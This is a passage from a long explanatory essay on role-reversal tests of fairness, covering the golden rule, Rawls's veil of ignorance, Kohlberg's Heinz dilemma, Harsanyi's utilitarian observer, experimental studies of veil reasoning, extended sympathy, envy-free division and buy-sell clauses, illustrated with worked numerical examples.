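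The drawback is that the veil mostly removes acceptance, in the chess player's sense of having no complaint. A person behind the veil looks after her own interests and makes no judgement about what anyone is entitled to. Rawls built the morality into the conditions of the choice instead. He did require the parties to choose only principles they could honour in good faith wherever they ended up, and this is the part of his theory closest to the golden-rule test.

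In the golden-rule test, the actor imagines being one recipient or, in Gensler's procedure, each affected person in turn. That is why the tender-hearted judge ended up with no sentence she could accept. Someone behind the veil has to consider all the positions together and choose a single rule for them, so she needs a way to trade one position off against another.

Rawls was also writing about something much larger than a weekend rota. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*, he was concerned with the "basic structure of society", roughly its constitution, laws and main economic arrangements. The manager can still ask which rule for filling shifts she would choose if she didn't know whose name would come up. But Rawls's reasons for expecting people to be very cautious depend on their whole lives being at stake, so she can't assume his answer is right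 for her.

### Moral musical chairs

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg (1927–1987) thought that people who traded places thoroughly enough would reach the same conclusions as they would behind the veil. He is best known for dividing the development of moral reasoning into six stages. In a passage that Boyd quotes in *The Character of Moral Development*, Kohlberg describes the sixth stage as reasoning from abstract principles and gives the golden rule as one example.

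Kohlberg called his procedure "moral musical chairs". Shawver (1979), in *Character and Ethics*, quotes his instructions, which come to this:

1. Imagine being each person in the dispute, and consider what that person would claim.
2. Where two claims conflict, imagine the two people trading places.
3. Drop any claim that depends on ignoring the other person's point of view.

In Kohlberg's "moral musical chairs," people imagine themselves in everyone's position in turn and keep only the claims they could make from any of them. Kohlberg called these claims reversible. The golden-rule test asks the actor to imagine only the recipient's position, while Rawls's veil of ignorance has people choose before they know which position is theirs. Kohlberg thought musical chairs and the veil were roughly equivalent, except that musical chairs starts from sympathy and the veil from self-interest.

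### Heinz and the druggist

Kohlberg's most famous interview question concerns a man called Heinz, whose wife is dying of cancer. A druggist has discovered a drug that might save her, and he charges ten times what it costs him to make. Heinz can raise only half the price. The druggist won't sell it for less or let him pay later, so Heinz breaks in and steals the drug.

Kohlberg's interviewers asked whether Heinz should have stolen the drug, whether he had violated the druggist's rights, and what sentence a judge should give him. Crain's *Theories of Development* (1985) explains that Kohlberg cared less about a yes or no than about the reasoning behind it. In the examples in Baylor University's *Moral Development*, a person at stage four says that Heinz should obey the law because stealing is a crime, while a person at stage six says that he should steal because life is more important than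 property.

The golden-rule test may not settle this dispute. Heinz might object to the break-in if he imagined being the druggist, and the druggist would certainly object to the refusal if he imagined needing the drug. If so, both the theft and the refusal fail the test.

In musical chairs, the players compare the druggist's claim to his property with the wife's claim to her life. If the druggist were in the wife's place, he would be dying for lack of a drug that the druggist had in stock, and Kohlberg thought he could not maintain his property claim there. If the wife were in the druggist's place, she would lose a dose of the drug, but she could still agree that somebody's life matters more. Only her claim holds up in both positions, so Heinz should steal the drug. Someone behind the veil would reach the same conclusion, because she would rather risk being a druggist whose store is broken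 into than a woman without the drug.

The case is easy because the stakes are so unequal. If the drug would give the wife only one more week, and the druggist needed the money for his own child's treatment, it would be much less clear whose claim would survive. They would need to know how much a week of life is worth, and they can't learn that by imagining themselves in each other's place. A druggist as committed to property as Hare's fanatic is to his ideal could also imagine himself in every position and still make the same claim.

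### What counts as trading places

In Boyd's quotation from him, Kohlberg says that reversibility is "not quite the same as universalizability". The druggist can universalize his position by saying that any druggist may charge what he likes. It is reversible only if he would also be willing to live with this as the customer's dying wife. Shawver mentions a four-year-old who kept seven of ten candy bars and gave one each to three other children, explaining that he had seven friends at home. His rule applies to every child with seven friends at home, but he would hardly have accepted it from one of the others. (Hare's universalizability would catch him too, because it covers imagined cases.)

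"Trading places" can mean several things. A child who thinks "if I hit him, he'll hit me" considers the other side only to work out what will happen to himself. A parent deciding whether a toddler may play near the road imagines being in the toddler's place but keeps her own mature judgement. A friend choosing a present tries to take on the other person's wishes, and a judge tries to give everyone's claims the same weight. Kohlberg treats such ways of thinking as steps in a progression, but a way of thinking that is harder to learn isn't always morally better. The parent is right to overrule the toddler's wishes, though treating an adult patient the same way would be insulting.

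Shawver objects that understanding another person's point of view doesn't commit anyone to treating that person fairly. Someone who has imagined it may put the other person first, put himself first or treat both alike. A confidence trickster, for example, may be very good at seeing things from his victim's point of view. Shawver argues that Kohlberg's procedure has nothing like Rawls's veil to guarantee equal treatment, so the two procedures could lead to radically different solutions.

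This is right about the first two of Kohlberg's steps. The third is meant to provide the guarantee, because the trickster would have to drop his claim to the victim's money. But it requires the players to drop only claims that ignore the other point of view, so a druggist who has fully considered the wife's point of view and still wants his price could keep his claim.

### Two policies

A numerical case makes the missing step easier to see. Suppose that two policies would give two people the following amounts of well-being, and that one scale can measure both:

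| Policy | First person | Second person | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 5 |

In 1953, almost two decades before Rawls's book, Harsanyi (1920–2000) imagined an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being anyone affected and picks whatever gives her the highest expected well-being. Because the chances are equal, her expected well-being is the group's average, so she chooses A. Rawls thought that people behind the veil would choose whatever makes the worst position they might occupy as good as possible. This rule, called maximin (short for "maximize the minimum"), selects B.

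Swapping places does not decide between them. If the two people trade places under A, they get 2 and 10 instead of 10 and 2, and both the average and the lowest figure stay the same. The golden-rule test doesn't settle the matter either. If the first person chooses A, she has to imagine getting 2 when she could have had 5, a loss of 3. If the second person chooses B, he has to imagine getting 6 when he could have had 10, a loss of 4. Somebody who will put up with a loss of 3 but not 4 can accept only A. Somebody who thinks no one should be left with 2 while another person has 10 can accept only B. (Hare's weighing of preferences would favour A, by 4 to 3.)

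Swapping helps in easier cases. Suppose B gave the first person 1 and the second person 6. The second person would still prefer B, but if the two swapped places under B, A would be better for both: the first person would get 10 rather than 6, and the second 2 rather than 1. The philosopher Patrick Suppes turned this kind of comparison into a formal principle. The principle can't rank the original policies, because A has the better top place and B has the better bottom one.

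### Equal odds or no odds

Let p be the chance of ending up in the worse place. Expected well-being is 10 − 8p under A and 6 − p under B, so A is better if p is less than 4/7, or about 57%. For Harsanyi's observer, p is 1/2, so A is better. Rawls answered that people behind the veil should not assign p any value.

People behind the veil know nothing about how many people in their society are rich, poor or enslaved. Rawls thought it would be reckless for them to treat these possibilities as equally likely when the decision will fix their own prospects and those of their descendants, who may ask them to justify it. He gave two further reasons for caution. His principles secure a decent minimum, and he assumed that people would care fairly little about gains beyond it. Other principles might lead to something nobody could accept, such as slavery. He agreed that maximin is a poor rule for most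 decisions but defended it for this one.

*Cultural theory and political philosophy* attributes Rawls's conclusion to cognitive biases, namely pessimism and aversion to risk and ambiguity. That seems unfair, because his argument depends so much on the special features of the choice. But without those features, only a very pessimistic person would choose by maximin.

Rawls also rejected the older idea of an impartial spectator, who sympathizes with everyone and satisfies as much of their combined desire as possible. A person may sensibly put up with pain today for a greater benefit tomorrow, because she will be the one who enjoys it. The spectator applies the same reasoning to separate people. Moving from B to A takes 3 from the second person and gives 4 to the first. That would be worthwhile if they were one person at two times of life, but they are two people, and the second gets nothing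 in return. Rawls complained that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons", and the same complaint applies to Hare's method.

Harsanyi replied in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). He imagined a New Yorker choosing between a tedious, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that he would have to take a plane to reach. Under maximin he must stay in New York because the plane might crash, however small the risk. Harsanyi pointed out that people who follow maximin still implicitly assign probabilities, since they behave as if the worst outcome were nearly certain. He also defended assuming equal odds of being anyone as a moral choice to give everyone's interests the same weight, so the assumption doesn't depend on knowing how likely anyone is to be rich or poor.

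Harsanyi's observer is less harsh toward the poor than it appears from the table, because the figures already measure well-being. If they were incomes, an extra dollar would normally do more good for a poor person than for a rich one. If well-being rose with the square root of income, for example, average well-being would be about 2.29 under A and 2.34 under B, so the observer would choose B.

Maximin looks worst when the numbers are extreme. If A gave the two people 1,000 and 4.9, the rule would still select B. Rawls thought such cases would hardly arise in a society that satisfied his other requirements, and he said maximin was not meant for small-scale decisions, such as how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi had used a medical example in which two people have pneumonia and there is enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy, while the second has terminal cancer and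 would live only a few months longer. Maximin would give the drug to the second person, who is worse off. Harsanyi found it strange that a basic moral principle should apply to constitutions but not to decisions in hospitals.

Harsanyi seems right that maximin is not a sensible general rule. But his defence of equal odds doesn't fully answer Rawls's point about separate persons. The observer can accept the risk of getting 2 because she also has a chance of getting 10, which the person who actually gets 2 never had.

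### Asking people to choose behind the veil

To find out what people actually choose, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) ran seven experiments with 6,261 participants, reported in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*. One used the footbridge dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pushes a sixth person into its path. Some participants first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six and said whether, from a purely selfish point of view, they would want the push. It would raise their chance of surviving from one in six to five in six. Then they judged the ordinary version, in which they knew they were not one of the six. The control group judged only the ordinary version.

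Those who had done the exercise were more likely to approve of the push. The same pattern appeared in a medical case, a question about self-driving cars and a real donation. *Want to be fair?* (Brancaccio and Shin, 2020) describes the donation as a choice between giving $200 to cure two people in India and giving the same amount to cure one in the United States.

The exercise involves arithmetic and imagining other people's positions as well as impartiality, so Huang and colleagues tried to separate their effects. In an experiment with 735 people, a car could swerve and kill its passenger or drive on and kill nine pedestrians. The veil group imagined having one chance in ten of being the passenger. A comparison group did a similar calculation with nine chances in ten of being the passenger, which isn't impartial between the ten people. The veil group later supported cars that minimize deaths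 more than the comparison group did. This is good evidence that giving everyone equal odds has an effect beyond making people think about probabilities.

Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, argue that the findings also support consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its outcomes. This is harder to accept, because the participants didn't choose between Rawls's rule, maximin, and Harsanyi's. Someone dies whether or not anyone pushes, so the worst outcome is the same either way and maximin gives no answer. The instructions also supplied Harsanyi's equal odds and told people to be selfish, so they needed only arithmetic to reach the utilitarian answer.

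Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, object to both instructions. With known odds, the option that saves more people is also less risky for the participant, so a cautious egoist and a utilitarian would make the same choice. In their version, participants imagine having a 50% chance of being the passenger and a 50% chance of being a pedestrian, however many pedestrians there are. They then have no selfish reason to prefer either option, yet they still tended to favour saving more lives. This version is closer to the golden-rule test because participants consider each role once.

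Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when American hospitals were worried about a ventilator shortage, Huang's group applied its method to a case in which only one ventilator is left. A 65-year-old arrives first and a 25-year-old moments later, and whoever gets the ventilator will live to 80. Participants judged whether it was acceptable for the doctor to give it to the younger patient.

| Who gets the ventilator | Older patient's age at death | Younger patient's age at death | Average | Lowest |
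|---|---|---|---|---|
| The older patient | 80 | 25 | 52.5 | 25 |
| The younger patient | 65 | 80 | 72.5 | 65 |

In the first study, 66% of those who had done the veil exercise approved of giving the ventilator to the younger patient, against 53% of the control group. A repeat with 1,256 people after exclusions found 61% against 53%. Among people aged 60 and over, approval rose from 33% without the exercise to 62% with it, which suggests that the exercise reduced a bias toward their own age group, though only 110 participants were that old. Harsanyi's and Rawls's approaches again favor the same choice, because the younger patient should get the ventilator whether we look at the average or the lowest age at death.

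In the repeat, 77% wanted the doctor to choose the younger patient when imagining they might be either patient, but only 61% of the same group then judged that choice morally acceptable. Some people evidently saw a difference between a gamble they would take for themselves and a decision a doctor may make for two other people.

### When the two rules compete

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) had people choose between helping the worst-off and maximizing the total. In five studies with 2,508 participants, each person joined a group of four harvesting trees from fields of unequal quality. An AI assistant would either collect trees for the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the best fields. Some participants chose the assistant's principle before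 learning which field they had, and others chose afterwards.

The odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 9.3 times as high behind the veil in the first study, and between 2.2 and 4.5 times as high in the next three. The participants' reasons were not the ones Rawls gave his self-interested parties, which weakens the apparent support for his argument. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in their choices behind the veil, while their attitude to risk accounted for less than 7%.

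Weidinger and colleagues then moved people to new fields and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. This comes close to the golden-rule test, because some of them now stood to lose by a principle that had helped them before. In the second study, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off kept to that principle when it no longer benefited them, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. Among people who had chosen the highest total, the figures were 29% and 33% respectively. The second round was hypothetical, so keeping to the principle cost nobody any money.

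The effect seems to depend on the wording. The fifth study labelled the principles only "Principle A" and "Principle B" and used charts to show who would get what. There, the veil made no significant difference to which principle people chose. People may need a description in words before they think about what is fair, or the phrase "most disadvantaged" may have prompted the answer.

Other experiments have produced different results. Weidinger and colleagues report that Frohlich and his co-workers found support for a mixed principle, which guarantees everyone a minimum and otherwise aims for a high total, but their own participants could not choose this principle. In a 138-person study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *+1 For the Veil of Ignorance* (2023), participants behind the veil preferred inequality that favoured those at the top. Once they knew their places, those at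 the bottom wanted more equality. *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno et al., 2023) tested separate versions of the veil based on Rawls and Harsanyi, and found that the order in which people received information seemed to matter.

Paulo and Pölzler (2020) argue in *X-Phi and Impartiality Thought Experiments* that a clear majority behind the veil is evidence for a moral judgement, provided that the veil is effective and its results are robust. There is fair evidence that the veil reduces self-serving bias, but its results so far are not very robust, since they change with the wording and the options offered. Even a large and stable majority for policy A would not answer Rawls's objection, because the person who ends up with 2 could ask why other people's willingness to gamble should bind her.

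## How have economists turned role reversal into formal conditions?

The person who ends up with 2 under policy A could object to the number as well as the gamble. Putting her at 2 and somebody else at 10 assumes a judge can compare how well off they are. The economist Kenneth Arrow (1921–2017), a founder of the modern theory of collective choice, at first refused to assume this. According to Suzumura (1996), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Extended Sympathy Type*, Arrow thought such comparisons had no meaning because they did not correspond to any difference that people could observe. Nobody can watch a person choose between being herself and being her colleague, as they can watch her choose between two shifts.

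Arrow later took that imaginary choice more seriously, and other economists worked out conditions of fairness based on it.

### Ranking positions

The economist Amartya Sen, in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* (1976), writes (x, i) for the position of being person i in outcome x. If x is a rota that gives the colleague the Saturday shift, (x, colleague) is the position of working it and (x, manager) is the position of having assigned it. An ordinary preference compares outcomes from one person's point of view. Arrow used "extended sympathy" for a wider judgement, in which one judge ranks the positions of different people. The judge might rank being the colleague on this rota below being the manager on another.

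Arrow defended these judgements in a 1978 paper, which later appeared in Spanish as *La simpatía extendida y la posibilidad de la elección social* (2014). His example is a sick person who would rather be well. If there were a cure, we could test her preference by offering to sell it to her, but she has the preference whether or not a cure exists. Arrow suggests treating everything that affects a person's satisfaction as if it were a good, including both wine and the ability to enjoy wine. People can't transfer that ability to each other, but they can still have a preference about having it.

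### Suppes's grading principle

Suppes (1966), in *Some Formal Models of Grading Principles*, used such rankings to say when one outcome is more just than another. For two people, outcome x is more just than outcome y if either of these conditions holds:

- Each person is at least as well off in x as in y, and at least one is better off.
- The same is true after the two people swap places in y.

Suppose a man can choose between two options. In the first, he gets $50 and his neighbour gets $30. In the second, he gets $40 and his neighbour gets $1,000. They are equally well off to begin with. The man prefers the first option and his neighbour the second, so the first condition doesn't rank the options. But if they swap places in the first option, the man gets $30 and his neighbour gets $50. Each would get more in the second option, so the second option is more just.

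Suppes illustrates a hard case with an arbitrator who has to send one person on holiday to Hawaii or New York and another to Florida or Chicago. She thinks Hawaii is the best trip, followed by Florida, New York and Chicago. Sending them to Hawaii and Florida is clearly better than sending them to New York and Chicago, but she may find it very difficult to compare Hawaii and Chicago with New York and Florida. Hawaii is better than both trips in the second pair and Chicago is worse than both, so swapping who goes where doesn't help, and the principle gives no ranking.

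The same gap appears in the prisoner's dilemma. The principle ranks two light sentences above two heavier ones, but it cannot compare either pair with the outcome in which one prisoner goes free and the other gets the maximum. Suppes therefore added a rule that people should choose an act that can never lead to an outcome less just than another available one. A prisoner who follows this rule stays silent, because confessing could leave both with the heavier sentences when they could have had the lighter ones.

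Suppes also found a game in which this rule works badly. If both players follow it, one gets the best of seven grades of result and the other gets the worst, while two self-interested players get the third and fourth best. The self-interested players' outcome seemed fairer to Suppes, who concluded that his theory could handle only some games, perhaps a small proportion.

The principle uses only comparisons that hold for everyone at once, which makes it weak but also acceptable to people with very different theories. Sen points out that it never conflicts with Harsanyi's observer, who adds up everyone's welfare, or with the version of Rawls's maximin that breaks ties by looking at the next worst-off person.

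Sen adds an equity condition to Suppes's principle to get Rawls's rule for two people. If one person is worse off than the other in both outcomes, and they disagree about which is better, the worse-off person's preference decides. For example, if two people get 10 and 2 under policy A, and 6 and 5 under policy B, the second person is worse off under both, so her preference for B decides. Sen finds this appealing for two people when nobody can measure how much each gains or loses. But he doubts that it makes sense in a community of a billion, where one person's preference could override everyone else's.

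### Judging a position by its occupant's tastes

Suppes let each judge rank what happens to both people by her own preferences, so the problem of the masochist returns. Suppose he ranks being beaten above being left alone, whoever is beaten. If beating his victim makes no difference to his own position, Suppes's principle implies that, by his ranking, the outcome with the beating is more just. Suppes accepted that the theory's success depends on the rankings themselves meeting some standard of justice, and said he had no interesting formal standard to offer.

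Sen's identity axiom (1970) supplies one. It requires the judge to rank each person's possible positions as that person would rank them:

(x, i) is at least as good as (y, i) if, and only if, person i finds x at least as good as y.

The victim would rather be left alone, so the masochist has to rank being the victim and left alone above being the victim and beaten. The outcome without the beating is now more just. Murakami and Nagahisa (2021) note in *On the resource allocation problems with interpersonal comparisons of welfare* that almost all the literature on extended preferences assumes this axiom.

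The axiom has much the same effect as the same-situation clause, but it includes nothing like the present-attitude clause. Like Hare's conditional reflection without Elstein's restriction, it handles the cases of the doctor and the unworldly debtor well but lets the addict's craving count in favour of the stolen pills.

An extended ranking also does not show whether the actor would accept the worse position. The identity axiom requires the manager to rank her colleague's position with the shift below his position without it, because he ranks them that way. She still has to ask whether she is willing to be in his position with the shift.

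A test by Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy (2000), in *Consistency between tastes and values*, examines the tastes themselves. Their example is Bob, a member of parliament who promotes laws against illegal immigration while employing Anita, an illegal immigrant, as a babysitter. The test has three steps:

1. Suppose that everyone shares Bob's self-interested tastes.
2. Combine these tastes by whatever method Bob thinks legitimate, such as adopting any change that benefits everybody.
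3. Check whether Bob finds the result morally acceptable.

If everyone wanted to hire someone like Anita, their combined preferences would favour a liberal immigration law, which Bob opposes. He can become consistent by dismissing Anita or by changing his politics, and the test does not determine which he should do. Gensler's theorem leaves people with a similar choice.

Gravel and colleagues also apply the test to income. If someone wants to maximize total welfare and also dislikes inequality, her own welfare must rise more slowly as she gets richer. Suppose instead that it rose with the square of her income, measured in thousands of dollars. A society of people like her would then get more total welfare from incomes of $90,000 and $10,000 (8,200) than from two incomes of $50,000 (5,000). If her welfare rose with the square root of income, the equal incomes would produce more total welfare,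 about 14.1 compared with 12.6.

Gravel and colleagues cite the golden rule as a precedent, but their test is closer to Kant's universal law and to Alger and Weibull's formula, because Bob has to imagine a country full of people like himself rather than imagine being Anita.

### Levels and differences

The identity axiom tells the judge how to rank the positions of any one person, but not how to compare one person's positions with another's. Economists distinguish two kinds of interpersonal comparison. A comparison of levels says who is better off, while a comparison of differences says who gains or loses more. Policies A and B show how much each rule requires:

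| Rule | What the judge must compare between people | Choice between A (10, 2) and B (6, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer what is better for someone and worse for nobody | Nothing | None |
| Suppes's principle | Levels | None |
| Maximin | Levels | B |
| Highest total | Differences | A |

If the judge can compare only levels, the numbers give only the order of the four positions. She could just as well write 10, 9, 8 and 2 as 10, 6, 5 and 2. Maximin would still choose B, but B's total would rise from 11 to 17 and exceed the other total, which stays at 12. A character in an imaginary dialogue by Sen can rank positions on any day but on weekdays, "when I feel ordinal", declines to measure the gaps between them.

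Arrow reports a theorem, based on work by Steven Strasnick and Peter Hammond, about rules for choosing between outcomes by comparing people's welfare levels alone. The rule must treat everyone alike, respect unanimous preferences, ignore people who are indifferent between the two outcomes, and compare any two outcomes without considering others. Only two rules qualify, one giving priority to the worst-off and the other to the best-off. A very mild equity requirement excludes the second.

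Arrow wasn't satisfied with the result because the surviving rule, like maximin, forbids large gains for everyone else if they impose even a tiny loss on the worst-off person. To allow such a change, the judge would have to go back to comparing differences, in this case the size of the loss and the size of the gains.

Arrow also had doubts about comparing levels. His argument requires every judge to make the same comparisons, but someone who has never had another person's inner qualities can only guess what satisfaction they bring. He also worried that describing a person as a list of qualities denies something important about individuality, though he wasn't sure how to defend this. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* (2014) raises much the same problem about identity as Flores did, and suggests that the judge should base her comparisons on sympathy, meaning care and concern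 for the other person, rather than on imagining being that person. This may avoid the puzzle about identity, but the comparison then no longer comes from role reversal.

### Fairness without envy

Economists can avoid comparing people's welfare by comparing only what they receive. An allocation is envy-free if nobody prefers another person's share to their own. In symbols, for every pair of people i and j,

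u_i(x_i) ≥ u_i(x_j)

Here x_i is i's share, x_j is j's share, and u_i measures how much i values a share. Both sides of the inequality use i's own tastes. "Envy" means only preferring another person's share to one's own, which a person can do without resentment.

Suppose Ann and Ben divide a cake that is half chocolate and half vanilla. They value the halves as follows:

| | Chocolate half | Vanilla half |
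|---|---|---|
| Ann | 9 | 3 |
| Ben | 4 | 8 |

If Ann takes the chocolate half and gives Ben the vanilla, neither envies the other, because Ann values her half at 9 and Ben's at 3, while Ben values his half at 8 and Ann's at 4. No one has to compare Ann's 9 with Ben's 8, so multiplying all of Ben's numbers by 100 would make no difference.

If Ann applies the literal golden rule, she asks whether she would accept the vanilla half herself. It is worth only 3 to her, so she may well say no. With the same-situation clause, she imagines having Ben's taste for vanilla and has no reason to object. The clause makes the golden-rule test give the same result as envy-freeness here, but the two can differ in other cases.

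Suppose the cake is plain and Ann takes 60% of it. Ben envies her, but Ann may be willing for someone to leave her with 40%, in which case she passes the golden-rule test. Now suppose she cuts the cake in half, but Ben baked it or hasn't eaten since yesterday. Neither can envy the other's share because the two are identical, yet Ann might object to getting only half if she were in Ben's position. The golden-rule test lets her consider where the cake came from and how hungry each of them is, while envy-freeness compares only the pieces.

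Envy-freeness also allows waste. If Ann and Ben throw the whole cake away, neither envies the other. Neither is envious if they each take half of the chocolate and half of the vanilla, but each then gets a share worth 6, and both would prefer the division that gives them 9 and 8. Economists therefore usually look for an envy-free allocation in which no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

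Trading from equal incomes is one way to find an allocation without envy. If everyone has the same amount to spend at the same prices, anyone could have bought what anyone else bought, so nobody envies another person's purchases. But if an ill woman spends most of her income on medicine and a healthy man spends most of his on wine, she doesn't envy him in the economists' sense, because she wouldn't exchange her medicine for his wine. Someone who imagined being ill might still object to the equal incomes.

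Murakami and Nagahisa consider a judge who ranks positions by extended sympathy and gives priority to the worst-off. They show that she can disagree with him and endorse the result of trading from equal incomes only if she treats whoever has goods worth more at market prices as better off. She would then have to say that the sick woman and the healthy man are equally well off because they spent the same amount.

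Envy-freeness works better for the weekend shift if the manager can pay a bonus. Suppose the colleague with two children would need at least $160 to prefer working on Saturday to having it free, while a childless teammate would need $100. If the teammate works for a $130 bonus, he prefers the shift with the money and the colleague prefers the free day, so neither envies the other. The same is true of any bonus from $100 to $160. If the colleague works instead, no bonus can prevent envy, because he needs at least $160 and the teammate would envy him for anything above $100. The shift therefore goes to the person who minds it less, as it did when Hare's method added up preferences, but now he receives a bonus for working it.

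### One cuts, the other chooses

Ann and Ben could also divide the cake by having Ann cut it and Ben choose a piece. Costa-Gomes and colleagues note that the game-theoretic solution to this procedure, known as divide-and-choose, agrees with the golden rule. They are interested in the general idea that an agent should consider how she would play each role, and divide-and-choose gives her a practical reason to do so.

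If Ann knows nothing about Ben's tastes, her safest choice is to cut two pieces she values equally. She could put two-thirds of the chocolate in one piece, and the rest of the chocolate with all the vanilla in the other. Each piece is worth 6 to her, so she is willing to receive either. Ben values the pieces at about 2.7 and 9.3, and takes the second. The cut protects Ben even if Ann is selfish, dishonest with herself, or bad at imagining other people's lives.

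Ann can do better if she knows Ben's tastes. She puts all the chocolate and a fifth of the vanilla in one piece, and leaves the remaining vanilla in the other. Ben values the pieces at 5.6 and 6.4, so he takes the vanilla. Ann gets a piece worth 9.6 to her instead of 6, and Ben's is worth 6.4 to him instead of 9.3. If she put nearly a quarter of the vanilla in her own piece, his would be worth just over 6 to him.

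The result is still envy-free, but Ann is no longer willing to receive Ben's piece, which is worth only 2.4 to her. She can say she would accept it if she had Ben's tastes, which satisfies the same-situation clause. But Ben could reply that she used what she knew about him to take nearly all the benefit of their different tastes, and ask whether she would accept the same from him. The procedure guarantees him half the cake's value by his own estimate and leaves anything beyond that to Ann.

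### One names a price, the other buys or sells

Some business partners agree to a similar procedure for ending the partnership. One partner names a price for half the business, and the other must either buy the first partner's half at that price or sell their own. Costa-Gomes and colleagues think this captures the spirit of the golden rule, since the partner who names a price for buying must also be ready to sell at it. They credit Gerchak and Fuller (1992) with the first theoretical analysis of these buy-sell clauses.

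Suppose Rosa and Tom each own half of a firm. The whole firm is worth $600,000 to Rosa and $800,000 to Tom. Rosa names a price for a half share, and Tom chooses whether to buy her half or sell his own at that price. Buying leaves him with a firm worth $800,000 to him, minus the price, while selling leaves him with the price, so he buys at any price below $400,000 and sells at any price above it.

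| Price Rosa names | What Tom does | What Rosa ends up with | What Tom ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | Buys | $300,000 | $500,000 |
| $390,000 | Buys | $390,000 | $410,000 |
| $410,000 | Sells | $190,000 | $410,000 |

If Rosa doesn't know what the firm is worth to Tom, she can protect herself by naming a price of $300,000, half its value to her. She then ends up with $300,000 whether he buys or sells, so she doesn't mind which side of the deal she is on. This is very close to the golden-rule test, except that Rosa could actually end up on either side instead of only imagining it.

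If she knows Tom's valuation, she can name $390,000 and gain $90,000 at his expense. She would hate to buy at that price, since she would have only $210,000 left after paying for Tom's half, but she knows he won't make her. Her price now reflects what she expects Tom to do and no longer what she would accept. If she slightly overestimates his valuation and names $410,000, she has to buy and ends up with $190,000.

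Knowing Tom's valuation helps her just as much if she wants to keep the firm. If the firm is worth $1,000,000 to her, her safe price is $500,000. Tom sells at that price, and each of them ends up with $500,000. If she names $410,000 instead, he still sells, and she keeps the extra $90,000.

In all these cases Tom gets at least half of what the firm is worth to him, provided he can afford to buy. If he has no savings and no bank will lend to him, Rosa can name $100,000 and he will have to sell her his half, which he values at $400,000. She has kept to the clause, but she would hardly find that price acceptable if she were the partner who couldn't raise the money.

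## What must be fixed before acceptance can be measured?

If Rosa doesn't know what the firm is worth to Tom, the price she names is a fairly good measure of what she would accept. The manager has no such procedure and just asks herself whether she would accept the weekend shift. Her answer depends on several things that the question doesn't specify.

Izzidien and Stillwell (2021), in *The Golden Rule as a Heuristic to Measure the Fairness of Texts*, adopt the golden-rule test as their definition of a fair act. Anyone who wants to measure fairness by that definition has to make six choices:

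- i is the person whose answer counts, such as the manager, her colleague or a neutral third party.
- d is the set of desires that person uses, which could be her own or the recipient's.
- k is what she knows about the recipient's situation.
- b is the alternative she compares the act with.
- a is the description of the act.
- r is the kind of response that counts as acceptance, such as a yes, a rating or a price.

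Acceptance is then a score S that depends on all six, and the act passes if the score reaches a pass mark t:

S(i, d, k, b, a, r) ≥ t

For a yes-or-no answer, S is 1 or 0 and t is 1. If the response is the lowest payment she would work the shift for, a lower figure means greater acceptance, so S is minus that payment and t is minus the bonus. If she wants $150 and the bonus is $130, S is −150 and t is −130, so S is less than t and the act fails.

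Gensler's version of the rule settles the first two choices. The actor answers, and she imagines having the recipient's desires, as Sen's identity axiom also requires, but keeps her own present attitudes. Gensler's routine also requires the actor to learn the facts, but it doesn't specify when she has learned enough. It leaves open what alternative the act is compared with, how the act is described, and what response counts as acceptance.

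### One shift, four scores

Suppose the manager rates how far she would accept the shift on a scale of 0 to 10, with a pass mark of 5. The ratings below are fictional. Each row changes one choice from the row above, but every row describes the act as "working this Saturday at three days' notice".

| What the manager imagines | What she knows | Alternative | Rating | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
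| Her own free Saturday | The rota | Nobody works | 7 | Fair |
| Her colleague's Saturday, with two small children | The rota | Nobody works | 4 | Unfair |
| Her colleague's Saturday | The rota, and that his mother would gladly take the children | Nobody works | 6 | Fair |
| Her colleague's Saturday | The rota, and that his mother would gladly take the children | A teammate works for a $130 bonus | 3 | Unfair |

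The same-situation clause rules out the rating of 7, because the manager is imagining her own Saturday. The rating of 4 came from missing a fact she could have learned by asking. But the ratings of 6 and 3 both follow Gensler's rule and differ only in what would have happened otherwise. To choose between them, someone has to decide whether the manager ought to have considered paying the teammate, which is already a question about fairness.

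The colleague's own answer might be 2. Counting it in place of the manager's would turn the test into the platinum rule.

How the act is described matters just as much. Izzidien and Stillwell discuss the sentence "The police arrested the hacker". Few hackers want to be arrested, so the arrest counts as unfair if the test asks whether the hacker would accept it. Izzidien and Stillwell suggest asking instead whether a hacker would be happy for someone to hack him. He wouldn't, but this shows only that hacking is unfair. His answer would be the same if the police had shot him, so it can't tell us whether an arrest is a fair response.

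### Pass marks, degrees and averages

A price is the easiest response to compare, but it measures how much a person minds, not whether she would have a complaint. A chess player might pay $20 to avoid losing a game and have no complaint against the opponent who beats her. A plain yes is closer to the consent in Gensler's proof, but it doesn't show how near she came to saying no. A rating does show this if she knows what she is rating. If she doesn't, a 7 might mean either that she would mind only a little or that she is fairly sure she wouldn't object.

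The pass mark only sorts acts into two groups, so it doesn't support reading the ratings as degrees of fairness, with a 7 fairer than a 6. Squaring the four ratings in the table gives 49, 16, 36 and 9, with a pass mark of 25. The steps from 3 to 4 and from 6 to 7 were the same size before squaring, but the second is now almost twice as large as the first (13 against 7). The verdicts are the same on both scales, so they can't show which scale is right.

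Even the order of the ratings may not show which acts are fairer. The manager might give 10 to lending someone a pen and 6 to working the shift because a pen matters less. Almost anyone would give a low rating to receiving a prison sentence, even a correct one.

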